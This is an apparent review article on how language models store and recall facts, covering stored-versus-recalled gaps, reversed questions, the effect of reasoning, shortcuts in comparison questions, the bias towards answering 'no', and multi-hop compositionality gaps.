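WikiProfile measures popularity by page views. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Of every 100 facts from the least-viewed pages, the model recalled about 60 directly, had encoded about 35 that it could not recall without thinking, and had not encoded about 5.

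In ten of the 13 models, the recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had large encoding gaps. The older explanation therefore still applies to small models, but for the strongest ones, most of the difficulty with rare facts of this kind is in recall.

### Rewording, indirect questions and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational questions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. The comparison gave no sign that models fail on stored facts because a question's wording differs from the text they learned.

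Their rewordings still named the subject directly, which people often don't do when they ask a question. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, placed the subject in a short story. Instead of asking for a country's official language, they described an invented person travelling there on business and asked which official language that person should use on local government forms. Nine open models answered such questions about 1,742 facts in five languages. Accuracy generally fell, most for capitals, native languages and the locations of headquarters. It changed little for questions about which continent a place is on, perhaps because there are so few continents to choose from. Larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

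Recall drops more clearly when the question is reversed. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a weakness called the reversal curse. All but one of the models tested on WikiProfile did worse on reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order.

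The difficulty with reverse questions disappeared in multiple choice, where they were easier than forward ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models do hold the link in both directions and have trouble only in producing it, because a model without the link should fail in either format.

The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. When the question is which band Bobby Paterson formed, the options include Love and Money. A model can check whether Paterson was the bassist of each listed band, using the forward link from band to bassist that it learned from the page. Success would then show that the forward link works once the band's name is supplied. Under either explanation the fact is stored, so the failure counts as one of recall. Whether the weights hold a separate link from Paterson to the band remains open.

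### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking helps models answer single-fact questions, such as where Oasis first played, even though these need no multi-step reasoning. It helps most where direct recall is weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare pages and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. In GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, leaving a gap of 2 points between them.

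Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight attempts is more likely to be right. It might let the model deduce the fact from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve the fact it has stored.

In most of the models trained to think, thinking increased the number of questions they answered correctly on nearly every attempt, which more varied answers alone would not explain. Thinking also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking helps models reach stored facts, though deduction may account for some of the gain, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it. The Gemma models, which reason only when a prompt tells them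 to, became less consistent with thinking. Writing out steps may therefore help recall only after training that rewards it.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates.

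Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If *c* of *N* samples are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 5 right answers in 100 samples, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%. A low *k* measures how often the model is right, and a high *k* measures whether the right answer is within its reach at all.

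Reasoning raised pass@k at every *k* up to 100, often by more at larger *k*, and nearly doubled some of Qwen3-32B's scores on SimpleQA Verified. If reasoning only made likely answers likelier, the gap should have shrunk as *k* grew, so reasoning also brought out correct answers that the models almost never gave without it. *Beyond Reasoning (2026)* reaches a similar view from training. It describes correct answers among a model's least likely outputs, and reports that reinforcement learning that rewards the model for its own rare correct answers can teach it to recall them directly.

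Gekhman and colleagues then tested two mechanisms on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. Every word a model writes takes another pass through the network, which might help even if the word means nothing. They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain came partly from the filler's length and not just from switching to reasoning mode. Filler never matched real reasoning, and on SimpleQA Verified, adding more helped only up to about 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and then began to hurt.

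The other mechanism is priming by related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without reasoning wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. To test whether such lists explained the improvement, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model then named the tenth king correctly, but it failed when given meaningless text of similar length instead. Across both question sets, the model was more accurate with the facts than with the meaningless text. On EntityQuestions, the list of facts alone worked as well as the full reasoning.

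Priming itself with facts can also mislead a model, because it may make some of them up. Gekhman and colleagues had a search-enabled model check the individual facts in up to 100 reasoning traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so these gaps overstate the harm. Comparing traces for the same question gave a smaller difference in the same direction. When the researchers simulated keeping only traces whose facts were all correct, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

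Reasoning helped no more with the SimpleQA Verified questions labeled as multi-step or requiring reasoning than with the simple ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the data did not establish that reasoning helped with these complex questions at all. However, 903 of the 1,000 questions are labeled single-hop, so the complex group was small and its margins of error were wide. The result is good evidence that reasoning helps with simple recall, but weak evidence about multi-hop questions.

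### How far the WikiProfile result reaches

WikiProfile's finding that strong models store 95% to 98% of facts applies to the kind of facts it tested. Calderon and colleagues took them from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages and deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure small models too. Most training sets include Wikipedia, even its least-viewed pages. Models may have stored much less about a local court ruling or a discontinued product, and the 95% to 98% figure does not carry over to such facts.

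The definition of encoding also depends on behaviour, because Calderon and colleagues did not look inside the models, whose weights are mostly secret. A page's opening may help a model guess the next name, so passing the test does not prove that the model stores the fact. The smallest Gemma model passed on only 14% of facts, so guessing alone seldom worked for it, but a larger model may guess better. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases (2026)* presents evidence that models organise their stored facts partly by the format of the task. A model might therefore store a fact in a form it can use to continue a text but not to answer a question. Better access would not help in that case, because the form needed to answer the question is missing from the weights.

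Most of the researchers work at Google. Eight of the 13 models are Google's, and the other five are OpenAI's. A Google model also wrote and filtered the questions and graded the answers. The earlier check with a GPT-5 judge covers the grading but not the choice of questions. This setup could more easily favour Gemini in a ranking than create the gap between storage and recall, which is equally clear in OpenAI's models. *Thinking to Recall* also comes mainly from Google, and the only non-Google model it tests is Qwen3-32B.

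In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied fact storage independently of Google. They used OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data, so they could count how often each entity's name appeared in it. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right one of four options for 86.5% of questions about common entities and 53.6% of questions about entities that appeared exactly once.

Ye and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the network's internal activity. It scored 82.3% for common entities and 84.3% for rare ones. The internal activity therefore separated right from wrong as well for names the model had seen once as for names it had seen often, even though its answers were less accurate for the rare names. At 32 billion parameters, the model's accuracy on rare entities rose to 68.2%, while the probe's score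 stayed at 84.3%.

The probe's score of 84% and the multiple-choice score of 54% are on different scales, so the 30-point gap does not measure how much knowledge the model fails to use. The probe still scored between 51% and 64% on questions about events after the model's training, when the model had no knowledge for it to find. A simpler result also suggests that the model has knowledge it fails to use. Five example questions, which taught the 7-billion-parameter model nothing about the entities, raised its accuracy on rare ones from 53.6% to 63.3%, but on common ones by only 2 points.

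*From Storage to Access (2026)* reviews more direct evidence from experiments that added chosen texts to a model's training. These experiments established that the facts were stored in its weights, but the model could still fail to produce them.

For the most obscure subjects, researchers may have no way to check a model's claims. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had GPT-5 mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in its own articles. They then compared a sample of the claims with Wikipedia and selected websites. On randomly chosen subjects, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were contradicted and 30.5% could not be settled. The supported share fell from 94.0% one link from the starting article to 56.0% six links away, while the contradicted share stayed at 2% or less. The unsettled claims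 may be correct but rare facts or plausible inventions. Any test that needs a reference answer leaves out subjects that can't be checked, so tests of rare facts mostly cover the better-documented ones.

### Rare facts with two accounts

Most tests of recall accept one answer, but sources sometimes disagree, and a model may have seen one account of a fact far more often than another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can give both accounts. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions. One asks what birth date sources reported for Mother Teresa, which one website gives as August 26, 1910 and another as August 27.

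To build it, Pan and colleagues collected web pages that a standard quality filter would have dropped from a training set. A language model picked out pairs of pages that disagreed about the same fact, and another wrote questions from them. The researchers kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources backed each answer and human reviewers approved it. The tested models answered closed-book, and a judge model graded each reply as complete recall if it gave every account and nothing wrong, partial recall if it gave only some of the accounts and nothing wrong, and a failure otherwise.

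| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best of the 32 models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, gave both accounts 52.4% of the time and almost always gave at least one. Larger models did much better than smaller ones in the same family, mainly because they failed less often. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete recall by 14 points but slightly lowered the rate for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models.

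The high rate of partial answers suggests that these facts are less obscure than their source pages. Mother Teresa, for example, is famous, and requiring authoritative support for each answer excludes facts that hardly anyone has recorded. A model may also give a partial answer without having forgotten the rest. In two cases that Pan and colleagues examined, a model with reasoning switched on treated one account as the consensus and left out the other. A user asking for a birth date may want only the consensus answer. ElephantBench is better treated as a test of whether a model reports a disagreement than as a measure of how often it is wrong.

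How often each account appears on the web helps predict how completely models recall a fact. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in their collection of low-quality pages. Where more documents supported the more common account, models failed less often but gave more partial answers. Where more supported the less common account, complete recall was about 15 points higher for each standard deviation of extra support. These are correlations, since most developers do not disclose their training data and the counts only approximate what it contains.

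Different models missed different accounts. If a user could pick the best reply from all 32 for each question, complete recall would reach 81.2%. On the other 206 questions, no model gave every account.

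## Comparison questions

To say which of two rivers is longer, a model has to recall both lengths, compare them and name the longer one. An error at any step can produce a wrong answer, but a blind guess is right about half the time.

### What a score means when there are two possible answers

Suppose a model recalls each value with probability *p* and picks a name at random whenever it lacks one or both. Its accuracy is then

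accuracy = *p*² + (1 − *p*²) / 2

If *p* is 0.7, the model recalls both values for 49% of pairs and guesses right on half of the remaining 51%, for an accuracy of 74.5%. Correcting for guessing, the share of pairs for which the model recalls both values is 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 75% means the model recalls both values for half the pairs, and an accuracy of 60% means it does so for a fifth.

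This correction assumes that knowing only one value doesn't help, which is often untrue. A model that knows only that the Danube is 2,850 kilometres long can safely call it longer than almost any other river. If a river is longer than a share *q* of all rivers, the better guess is right with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger, and the average over randomly chosen rivers is 75%. A model that guesses this well from a single value has an accuracy of (1 + *p*) / 2, which is 85% when *p* is 0.7. A *p* of 0.5 is enough to score 75%.

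A model can answer comparison questions better than chance without knowing either value. In the pairs that Lehmann and colleagues tested, the more popular country had the larger population 68% of the time, so a model that always named the more popular country would be right that often. The same rule would score 61% on river lengths but only 24% on atomic numbers, because popular elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, tend to have low atomic numbers.

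### Choosing against their own numbers

A model may therefore answer correctly without using the two values. To find out how often models use the values they can recall, Lehmann and colleagues asked them the comparison question and, separately, asked for each value.

They took ten numerical attributes from Wikidata, a public database: atomic numbers, building heights, city and country populations, mountain elevations, the heat of chilli peppers, social media followers, river lengths, stadium capacities and university enrolments. For each attribute they used up to 1,000 of the entities with the most page views, so the test covers few of the rare entities whose values are hardest for models to recall. They sorted the entities by value, split the list in half and gave each entity one random partner from each half, which produced a mix of near ties and easy pairs.

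Each pair appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger entity and three for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. Three other prompts asked for an entity's value, and the researchers kept the answer in which the model was most confident. The ten open-weight models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they answered without written reasoning.

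Three measures summarise the results:

- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of comparisons that the model answered correctly.
- **Numerical accuracy** is the share of comparisons that the model's own numbers put in the right order.
- **Internal consistency** is the share of comparisons in which the model chose the entity that its own numbers favoured.

If a model gives 2,800 kilometres for the Danube and 1,300 for the Rhine but names the Rhine as longer, its numbers are accurate enough to compare the rivers, and its wrong answer contradicts them.

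Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy for every model. The smallest models barely beat chance on comparisons, although ordering the pairs by their own numbers would have given better answers. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy did not always. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had higher numerical accuracy than much bigger models but answered fewer comparisons correctly.

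Some of the gap may come from the method. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers' program took the one closest to the truth, which raises measured numerical accuracy. The researchers also dropped cases in which a model gave no usable answer. Llama 3 8B failed to give a number 11.4% of the time, presumably more often for entities it knew less well, so its numerical accuracy may have been measured on easier entities. Neither choice is likely to explain the whole gap, since OLMo 2 7B almost never failed to give a number and still did badly on comparisons.

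Someone building a system on a small model would do better to ask it for the two numbers separately and have a program compare them.

### Separating order, popularity and association

Lehmann and colleagues examined three cues that could sway a model away from its numbers: which name comes first in the question, how popular each name is, measured by page views, and how closely each name is associated with words such as "longest" rather than "shortest". They estimated association from word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. By this measure, Mount Scenery, on the Caribbean island of Saba, looks higher than Half Dome in California, although it is 887 metres high and Half Dome is 2,693.

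In ordinary data, these cues correlate with the correct answer and with one another. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, and writers often call it the highest, so a model that picks Everest might be using any of these cues or its knowledge of the height.

To separate them, the researchers labelled each comparison with four yes-or-no features: whether popularity favoured the right answer, whether association favoured it, whether the larger entity came first, and whether the model's own numbers gave the right order. For each wording, they sampled equally from the 16 possible combinations of features, taking as many comparisons from each as the smallest one contained. In the resulting set, every feature is present half the time and none predicts another. Balancing also shrinks the sample. For Qwen3-32B, it kept 3,872 of 18,322 river comparisons but only 90 of 4,704 country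 comparisons.

The effect of each feature is a risk ratio, a measure from epidemiology:

risk ratio = accuracy when the feature is present / accuracy when it is absent

A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. Some models favour the first name and others the second, so the researchers inverted any ratio below 1 for name order and reported only the size of the effect.

| Feature | Risk ratio |
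|---|---|
| Order | The strongest cue in every model; nearly 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
| The model's own numbers | Rises with size, to about 1.5 in the largest models |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |

Qwen3-1.7B was about twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model tended to choose. In most of the small and medium models, the order of the names mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right.

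Risk ratios allow comparisons between cues within one model, but not between models. A cue that adds 10 points to an accuracy of 40% has a ratio of 1.25, while the same 10 points added to 80% give 1.125. The balanced set also controls only for measured cues. The effects of popularity and association are small enough that a fairly weak unmeasured cue could account for them. The order effect is much more secure, because every pair appeared in both orders.

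Models were also generally less accurate when asked for the smaller entity than for the larger one, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

### When larger models follow their numbers

The researchers next trained a simple statistical model to predict which name each language model would choose, using only order, popularity and association. For the smallest language models, its predictions were more accurate than predictions based on the models' own numbers. For the larger ones, predictions based on the numbers were more accurate, although the three cues still correctly predicted about 65% of their choices.

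They then looked at comparisons in which a model's numerical estimates favored one name and the cues favored the other. The largest models tended to follow their estimates when the two values were far enough apart that even rough estimates would give the right order. They tended to follow the cues when their estimates were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the prompt. The smallest models showed almost no such pattern. The average gap between the two values was 0.79 standard deviations larger when a 32-billion-parameter model followed its estimates than when it followed the cues. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.04.

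This accounts for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which had good numbers but often followed cues that contradicted them. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose more sensibly between two strategies, knowledge and shortcuts. Their data also fit a simpler account, in which a model adds up everything that favours each name. The influence of order would then be about the same for every pair, while the influence of the numbers would grow with the gap between them. The cues would therefore decide close pairs without the model choosing a strategy. The analysis describes when each pattern occurs but does not test what causes it.

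The researchers tested more directly what models rely on by taking comparisons in which the numbers and the cues had agreed, swapping the two names and asking again. In almost every model, about 30% of the answers stayed the same even though the cues now favoured the other name. Smaller and medium models, especially OLMo 2 7B, often switched to whichever name the new order favoured.

### Where the shortcuts come from

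OLMo 2's developers released copies of the models saved during training, so researchers can see when the shortcuts appear. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe three phases. Models first name the entity that appeared more often in the training data, then the one in a favoured position in the question, and only later the one with the larger value.

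One example asks whether France or Brazil is larger. The training text mentions France about 211.5 million times and Brazil about 67.3 million times, so a model in the earliest phase answers France. Choosing the country mentioned more often is a useful rule because such countries do tend to be larger (correlation 0.62 on a logarithmic scale).

OLMo 2's 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions never got past the position phase on country areas during the main stage of training. The 13-billion version began to use the real areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. In the earliest saved copy of the 32-billion version, frequency best explained the answers on 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine kinds that ask for the smaller entity. The more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer to those, so the model was probably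 responding to familiarity rather than to a rough idea of size.

Chan and colleagues also trained much smaller models (163 million parameters) on web text mixed with sentences that state correct comparisons. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the text or less, the models stopped at the position phase. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they skipped the position phase. Training on text that mentioned all countries about equally often weakened the frequency phase and led the models to compare correctly earlier. These experiments show that the training data cause the shortcuts in very small models. For the larger OLMo models, the only evidence is that the same phases appear in the same order.

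The researchers suggest that the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions lacked the capacity to learn the task. A shortage of facts cannot be the whole reason, because the finished 7-billion version in Lehmann's study ordered pairs more accurately by the numbers it gave for each item than by direct comparison.

### Writing out the comparison

Having the model reason in writing before it answers should remove the problem, because both lengths are then in its input. Lehmann and colleagues tested this on the three Qwen3 models, allowing up to 1,024 words or word fragments of reasoning. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points and internal consistency by nearly as much. Reasoning also narrowed the gap between small and large models. On the balanced set, the effects of order, popularity and association became negligible in the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, but order still had a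 decisive effect on the 1.7-billion one.

But consistency stayed well below 100%. In a sample of the reasoning that the researchers read, a model often seemed to choose a name first and then produce numbers to justify it. Sometimes it skipped the reasoning or ran out of space. It also often recalled different numbers from the ones it gave when asked directly.

One example asks which river is shorter, the Breg or the Krka. The Breg, a headstream of the Danube in Germany, is 49 kilometres long, and the Krka in Croatia is 73. When asked directly for the lengths, Qwen3-32B gave 120 kilometres for the Breg and 76 for the Krka, which would make the Krka shorter. When comparing the rivers, its reasoning placed both in Croatia and suggested about 30 kilometres for the Breg and 70 for the Krka, but noted that these might be the wrong way round. The reasoning also included the inference that a river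 known for its waterfalls is probably long. Its final answer, the Breg, was correct.

The consistency measure counts this answer as a failure because it contradicts the numbers the model gave earlier. But the reasoning produced a better estimate for the Breg, which fits the earlier finding that thinking helps models recall single facts. Some of the remaining inconsistency therefore reflects better recall, although the argument about waterfalls shows that the reasoning can also include guesses based on reputation.

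### Finding the step that failed

One can diagnose a single comparison, such as the one between these two rivers, by asking the model four questions in separate conversations, so that it can't read its earlier answers. The questions are how long the Breg is, how long the Krka is, "Which river is shorter, the Breg or the Krka?", and the same question with the names reversed.

| The model's own numbers | "Breg" both times (right) | "Krka" both times (wrong) | Answer changes with the order |
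|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, such as 50 and 70 | The numbers and the answer agree | The model had the values but something else, such as popularity, outweighed them | The model had the values but order decided |
| Wrong order, such as 120 and 76 | The answer came from a cue or from a better estimate than the one it gave | Recall failed, and the answer followed the wrong numbers | Recall failed, and order decided |

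Qwen3-32B's direct figures of 120 and 76 belong in the bottom row. The Krka figure is close, so the model failed to recall the length of the Breg, and supplying that length should be enough to correct its numbers. In the top row, the model already has both lengths, so another source for them would add little. Asking it to write both down before choosing is more likely to help.

Another useful check is to ask which river is longer as well as which is shorter. A model that names the same river both times has not accounted for the difference between the questions. If a model's answers vary by chance, it needs several attempts at each question before the table is informative.

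A stricter score counts a pair as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. A model that always picks the first name scores 50% on ordinary scoring and 0% on the stricter score. A model that guesses at random each time gets 25% on the stricter score. This score doesn't correct for popularity, because a model that always names the more famous river gives the same answer in both orders.

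### Yes-or-no comparisons

Some comparison questions ask whether two things match, such as "Were Robert Graves and Dino Buzzati from the same country?" Recall errors make models more likely to answer "no" to such questions. Suppose a model recalls each writer's country correctly 90% of the time and otherwise names a wrong one. When the countries match, it answers "yes" only about 81% of the time, because it has to recall both correctly. When they differ, it almost always answers "no" correctly, because an error rarely produces a match. So even a model with no preference for either word would be much less accurate when the correct answer is "yes".

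Models also have a preference for the word itself. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) put the same question in two formats, one answered with yes or no and the other with a choice between two full statements. In each format they subtracted accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" from accuracy on questions whose answer is "no". Their bias score is half the difference between the two results:

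bias = ½ × (gap in yes-or-no format − gap in statement format)

A model that scores 30 points higher on "no" questions than on "yes" questions in the yes-or-no format, and 10 points higher in the statement format, has a bias of 0.1. Both formats need the same facts, so subtracting one gap from the other removes the part caused by faulty recall.

The study covered GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. The questions were sorted by whether each model's knowledge of the answer was correct, wrong or absent. The bias towards "no" was strongest where knowledge was absent, and there it appeared in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. The bias did not shrink with model size, since GPT-4o was more biased than Mistral 7B.

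Two of the sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, contain comparison questions. But the researchers used GPT-4o to turn the questions from these sets into yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer, so the results cover yes-or-no questions in general and do not show performance on comparisons alone.

Song and colleagues also tried several remedies:

- Supplying the relevant text reduced the bias, although it remained higher where the model had lacked the knowledge or believed something false.
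- Offering "unanswerable" as an option usually reduced it as well, but at a cost. Where Qwen2.5 7B lacked the knowledge and the truth was "yes", 94% of its "no" answers became "unanswerable", against 30% of its "yes" answers. Where it did know, it also gave up 60% of its correct "no" answers. GPT-4o gave up only 7%.
- Labelling the choices "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" reduced the preference for "no" in most cases for every model except Mistral, apparently because the model no longer had to write the word "no".
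- Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the bias worse in most cases, whereas it helped the Qwen3 models decide which entity was larger. None of these four models had the training in long reasoning that Qwen3 has, which may explain the difference.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree, as people do in surveys, and instead found a bias toward "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A and B options with yes and no increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

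The habit persists in more recent models, at least on moral questions. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, to judge short stories in six languages. They asked both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right, so the same verdict needed a "yes" to one question and a "no" to the other. All eight models leaned towards "no" in all six languages. On average, a model was 22 percentage points less likely to reach a verdict when it required "yes" than when it required "no". Moral questions have no reference answer, so these results do not show how many factual errors the habit causes.

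A benchmark in which most pairs differ will hide a bias toward answering "no", because "no" is usually correct. Reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" questions reveals the bias.

### Frontier models

HotpotQA, whose questions were written from Wikipedia, is a standard source of comparison questions. According to *More Context, Same Budget* (2026), 1,487 of the 7,405 questions in its development set are comparisons, and the rest are bridge questions, which require finding an unnamed entity first. Recent models can answer many HotpotQA questions from memory. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a closed-book score of 0.67 on questions taken from HotpotQA when the model had to give its best guess. *GRASP* (2026) describes the set as nearly solved and found that Google's Gemini did surprisingly well on it without any passages. These results don't separate comparisons from bridge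 questions, and neither do the closed-book scores for GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA in *Hi-Q* (2026).

*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) does report comparison and bridge questions separately, for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. One version was trained to use a search tool but never used it. It still did well on comparison questions, but it came second from last among the systems tested on bridge questions, which don't give two names to choose from. Lehmann's small models barely beat chance on comparisons, so this version's good score probably came largely from guessing and shortcuts.

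Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the clearest closed-book scores for larger models in *CORTEX*. They tested eight models, all since superseded, on 917 questions they generated in Chinese, each drawing on two documents from different fields. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Bridge, closed-book | Comparison, closed-book | Comparison, with both documents |
|---|---|---|---|
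| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 32.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.3% | 31.7% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.9% | 28.6% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.9% | 24.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.6% | 21.6% | 73.4% |

All eight models did worse on comparison questions than on bridge questions. Their comparison scores were also well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so most of these questions presumably ask for more than a name, such as a description of how two things differ. When guessing doesn't help, needing two facts from unrelated fields makes a question harder. The models scored high when given both documents, which suggests that they can usually make the comparison but lack the facts.

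Results are similar for specialised figures. On comparison questions about World Bank economic reports, four models in *AfriEconQA* (2026) scored 0.096 to 0.378 out of 1 from memory and 0.455 to 0.533 with retrieved text.

None of these tests included questions about the underlying values or reversed the order of the names, so they cannot show whether a frontier model that gets a comparison wrong lacked a value or failed to use it. The detailed evidence on that covers only open models of up to 32 billion parameters. In those models, both greater size and written reasoning weakened the shortcuts, so the shortcuts are probably weaker still in today's frontier models, though it is unknown by how much.

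## Multi-hop questions

Each extra fact in a chain gives a model another chance to make an error. If a model recalls 90% of single facts and its errors are independent, it recalls both facts for 81% of two-hop questions. The share falls to 73% for three hops and 66% for four. To get 90% of four-hop questions right, the model would have to recall more than 97% of single facts.

These figures hold only if a model can always combine the facts it recalls. Models also often fail to combine facts when they have to answer without writing out any steps.

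### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues gave this failure a name, the compositionality gap. As *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* explains, it covers the questions a model misses even though it can answer each hop separately:

compositionality gap = questions missed despite knowing every hop / questions for which the model knows every hop

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 two-hop questions and knows both facts for 810 of them. If it gets 300 of those 810 right, the gap is 510 / 810, or 63%. Its overall accuracy of about 30% would not distinguish the 190 questions for which it lacked a fact from the 510 for which it knew both facts but failed to connect them. More knowledge would help only with the 190.

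Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions from MQuAKE, a set with up to four hops, by whether a model got the whole question right and whether it got each hop right. They used two fairly old open models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. Their counts imply these gaps:

| Hops | GPT-J 6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 56% | 41% |
| Three | 73% | 59% |
| Four | 81% | 59% |

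GPT-J failed four out of five four-hop questions even when it could state every fact involved. Llama 3 did better at every chain length but still missed most of the longer chains.

### How a network could chain two facts without writing

Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32. Each word of the question passes through the layers in order, and at every layer the network can use what it has computed for earlier words. A model that has to answer immediately makes one pass through the layers before it produces the first word of its reply.

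*Lessons* uses the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" In the standard account, the lower layers identify the performer, John Lennon, who is the bridge entity, and the higher layers then retrieve his spouse, Yoko Ono. This works only if the network stores the fact about his marriage in a later layer than the one where it identifies him. If it identifies Lennon at layer 20 but stores that fact at layer 10, it has already passed the layer it needs.

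If facts were spread evenly over the layers, two of them would be in the right order about half the time, so wrong order alone would leave at least 50% of a model's chains intact. *Lessons* tested whether order was the obstacle by teaching Llama 3 8B invented first-hop facts using only the bottom 12 layers and invented second-hop facts using only the next 12. The model still could not combine them, so something besides order was preventing it.

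Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on a small eight-layer network trained from scratch. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, which gave them 40,000 single facts. They trained the network on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop combinations built from 95% of the facts. Here, "practised" facts are the 95% used in those combinations, and "unpractised" facts are the 5% that appeared only individually.

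On new two-hop questions, the network eventually got every chain of two practised facts right. With more training, it also learned to handle chains that began with an unpractised fact. But when the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long the network trained, even though it had learned both facts.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to what the upper layers learn. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just convert it into an output word. A chain of facts requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, starting from the bridge entity. They learn to do that only for facts that appeared as the second hop of a chain in training.

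Two results support this account. Linear formulas could predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less accurately for chains. The researchers also trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, presented one at a time in the network's internal format. Accuracy on the failing chains rose substantially, though training had still never included those facts in a chain.

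### Running the same layers twice

Another remedy is to run the layers that hold the facts a second time. Zhang and colleagues built a looped transformer that runs one four-layer block twice, so the second pass can look up any fact that the first pass can. The table shows the accuracy of looped networks on new chains. The "GPT" and "Llama" versions differ in design. The Wikidata tests used sentences in ordinary language.

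| Network and facts | Both facts practised | Only the second practised | Only the first practised | Neither practised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
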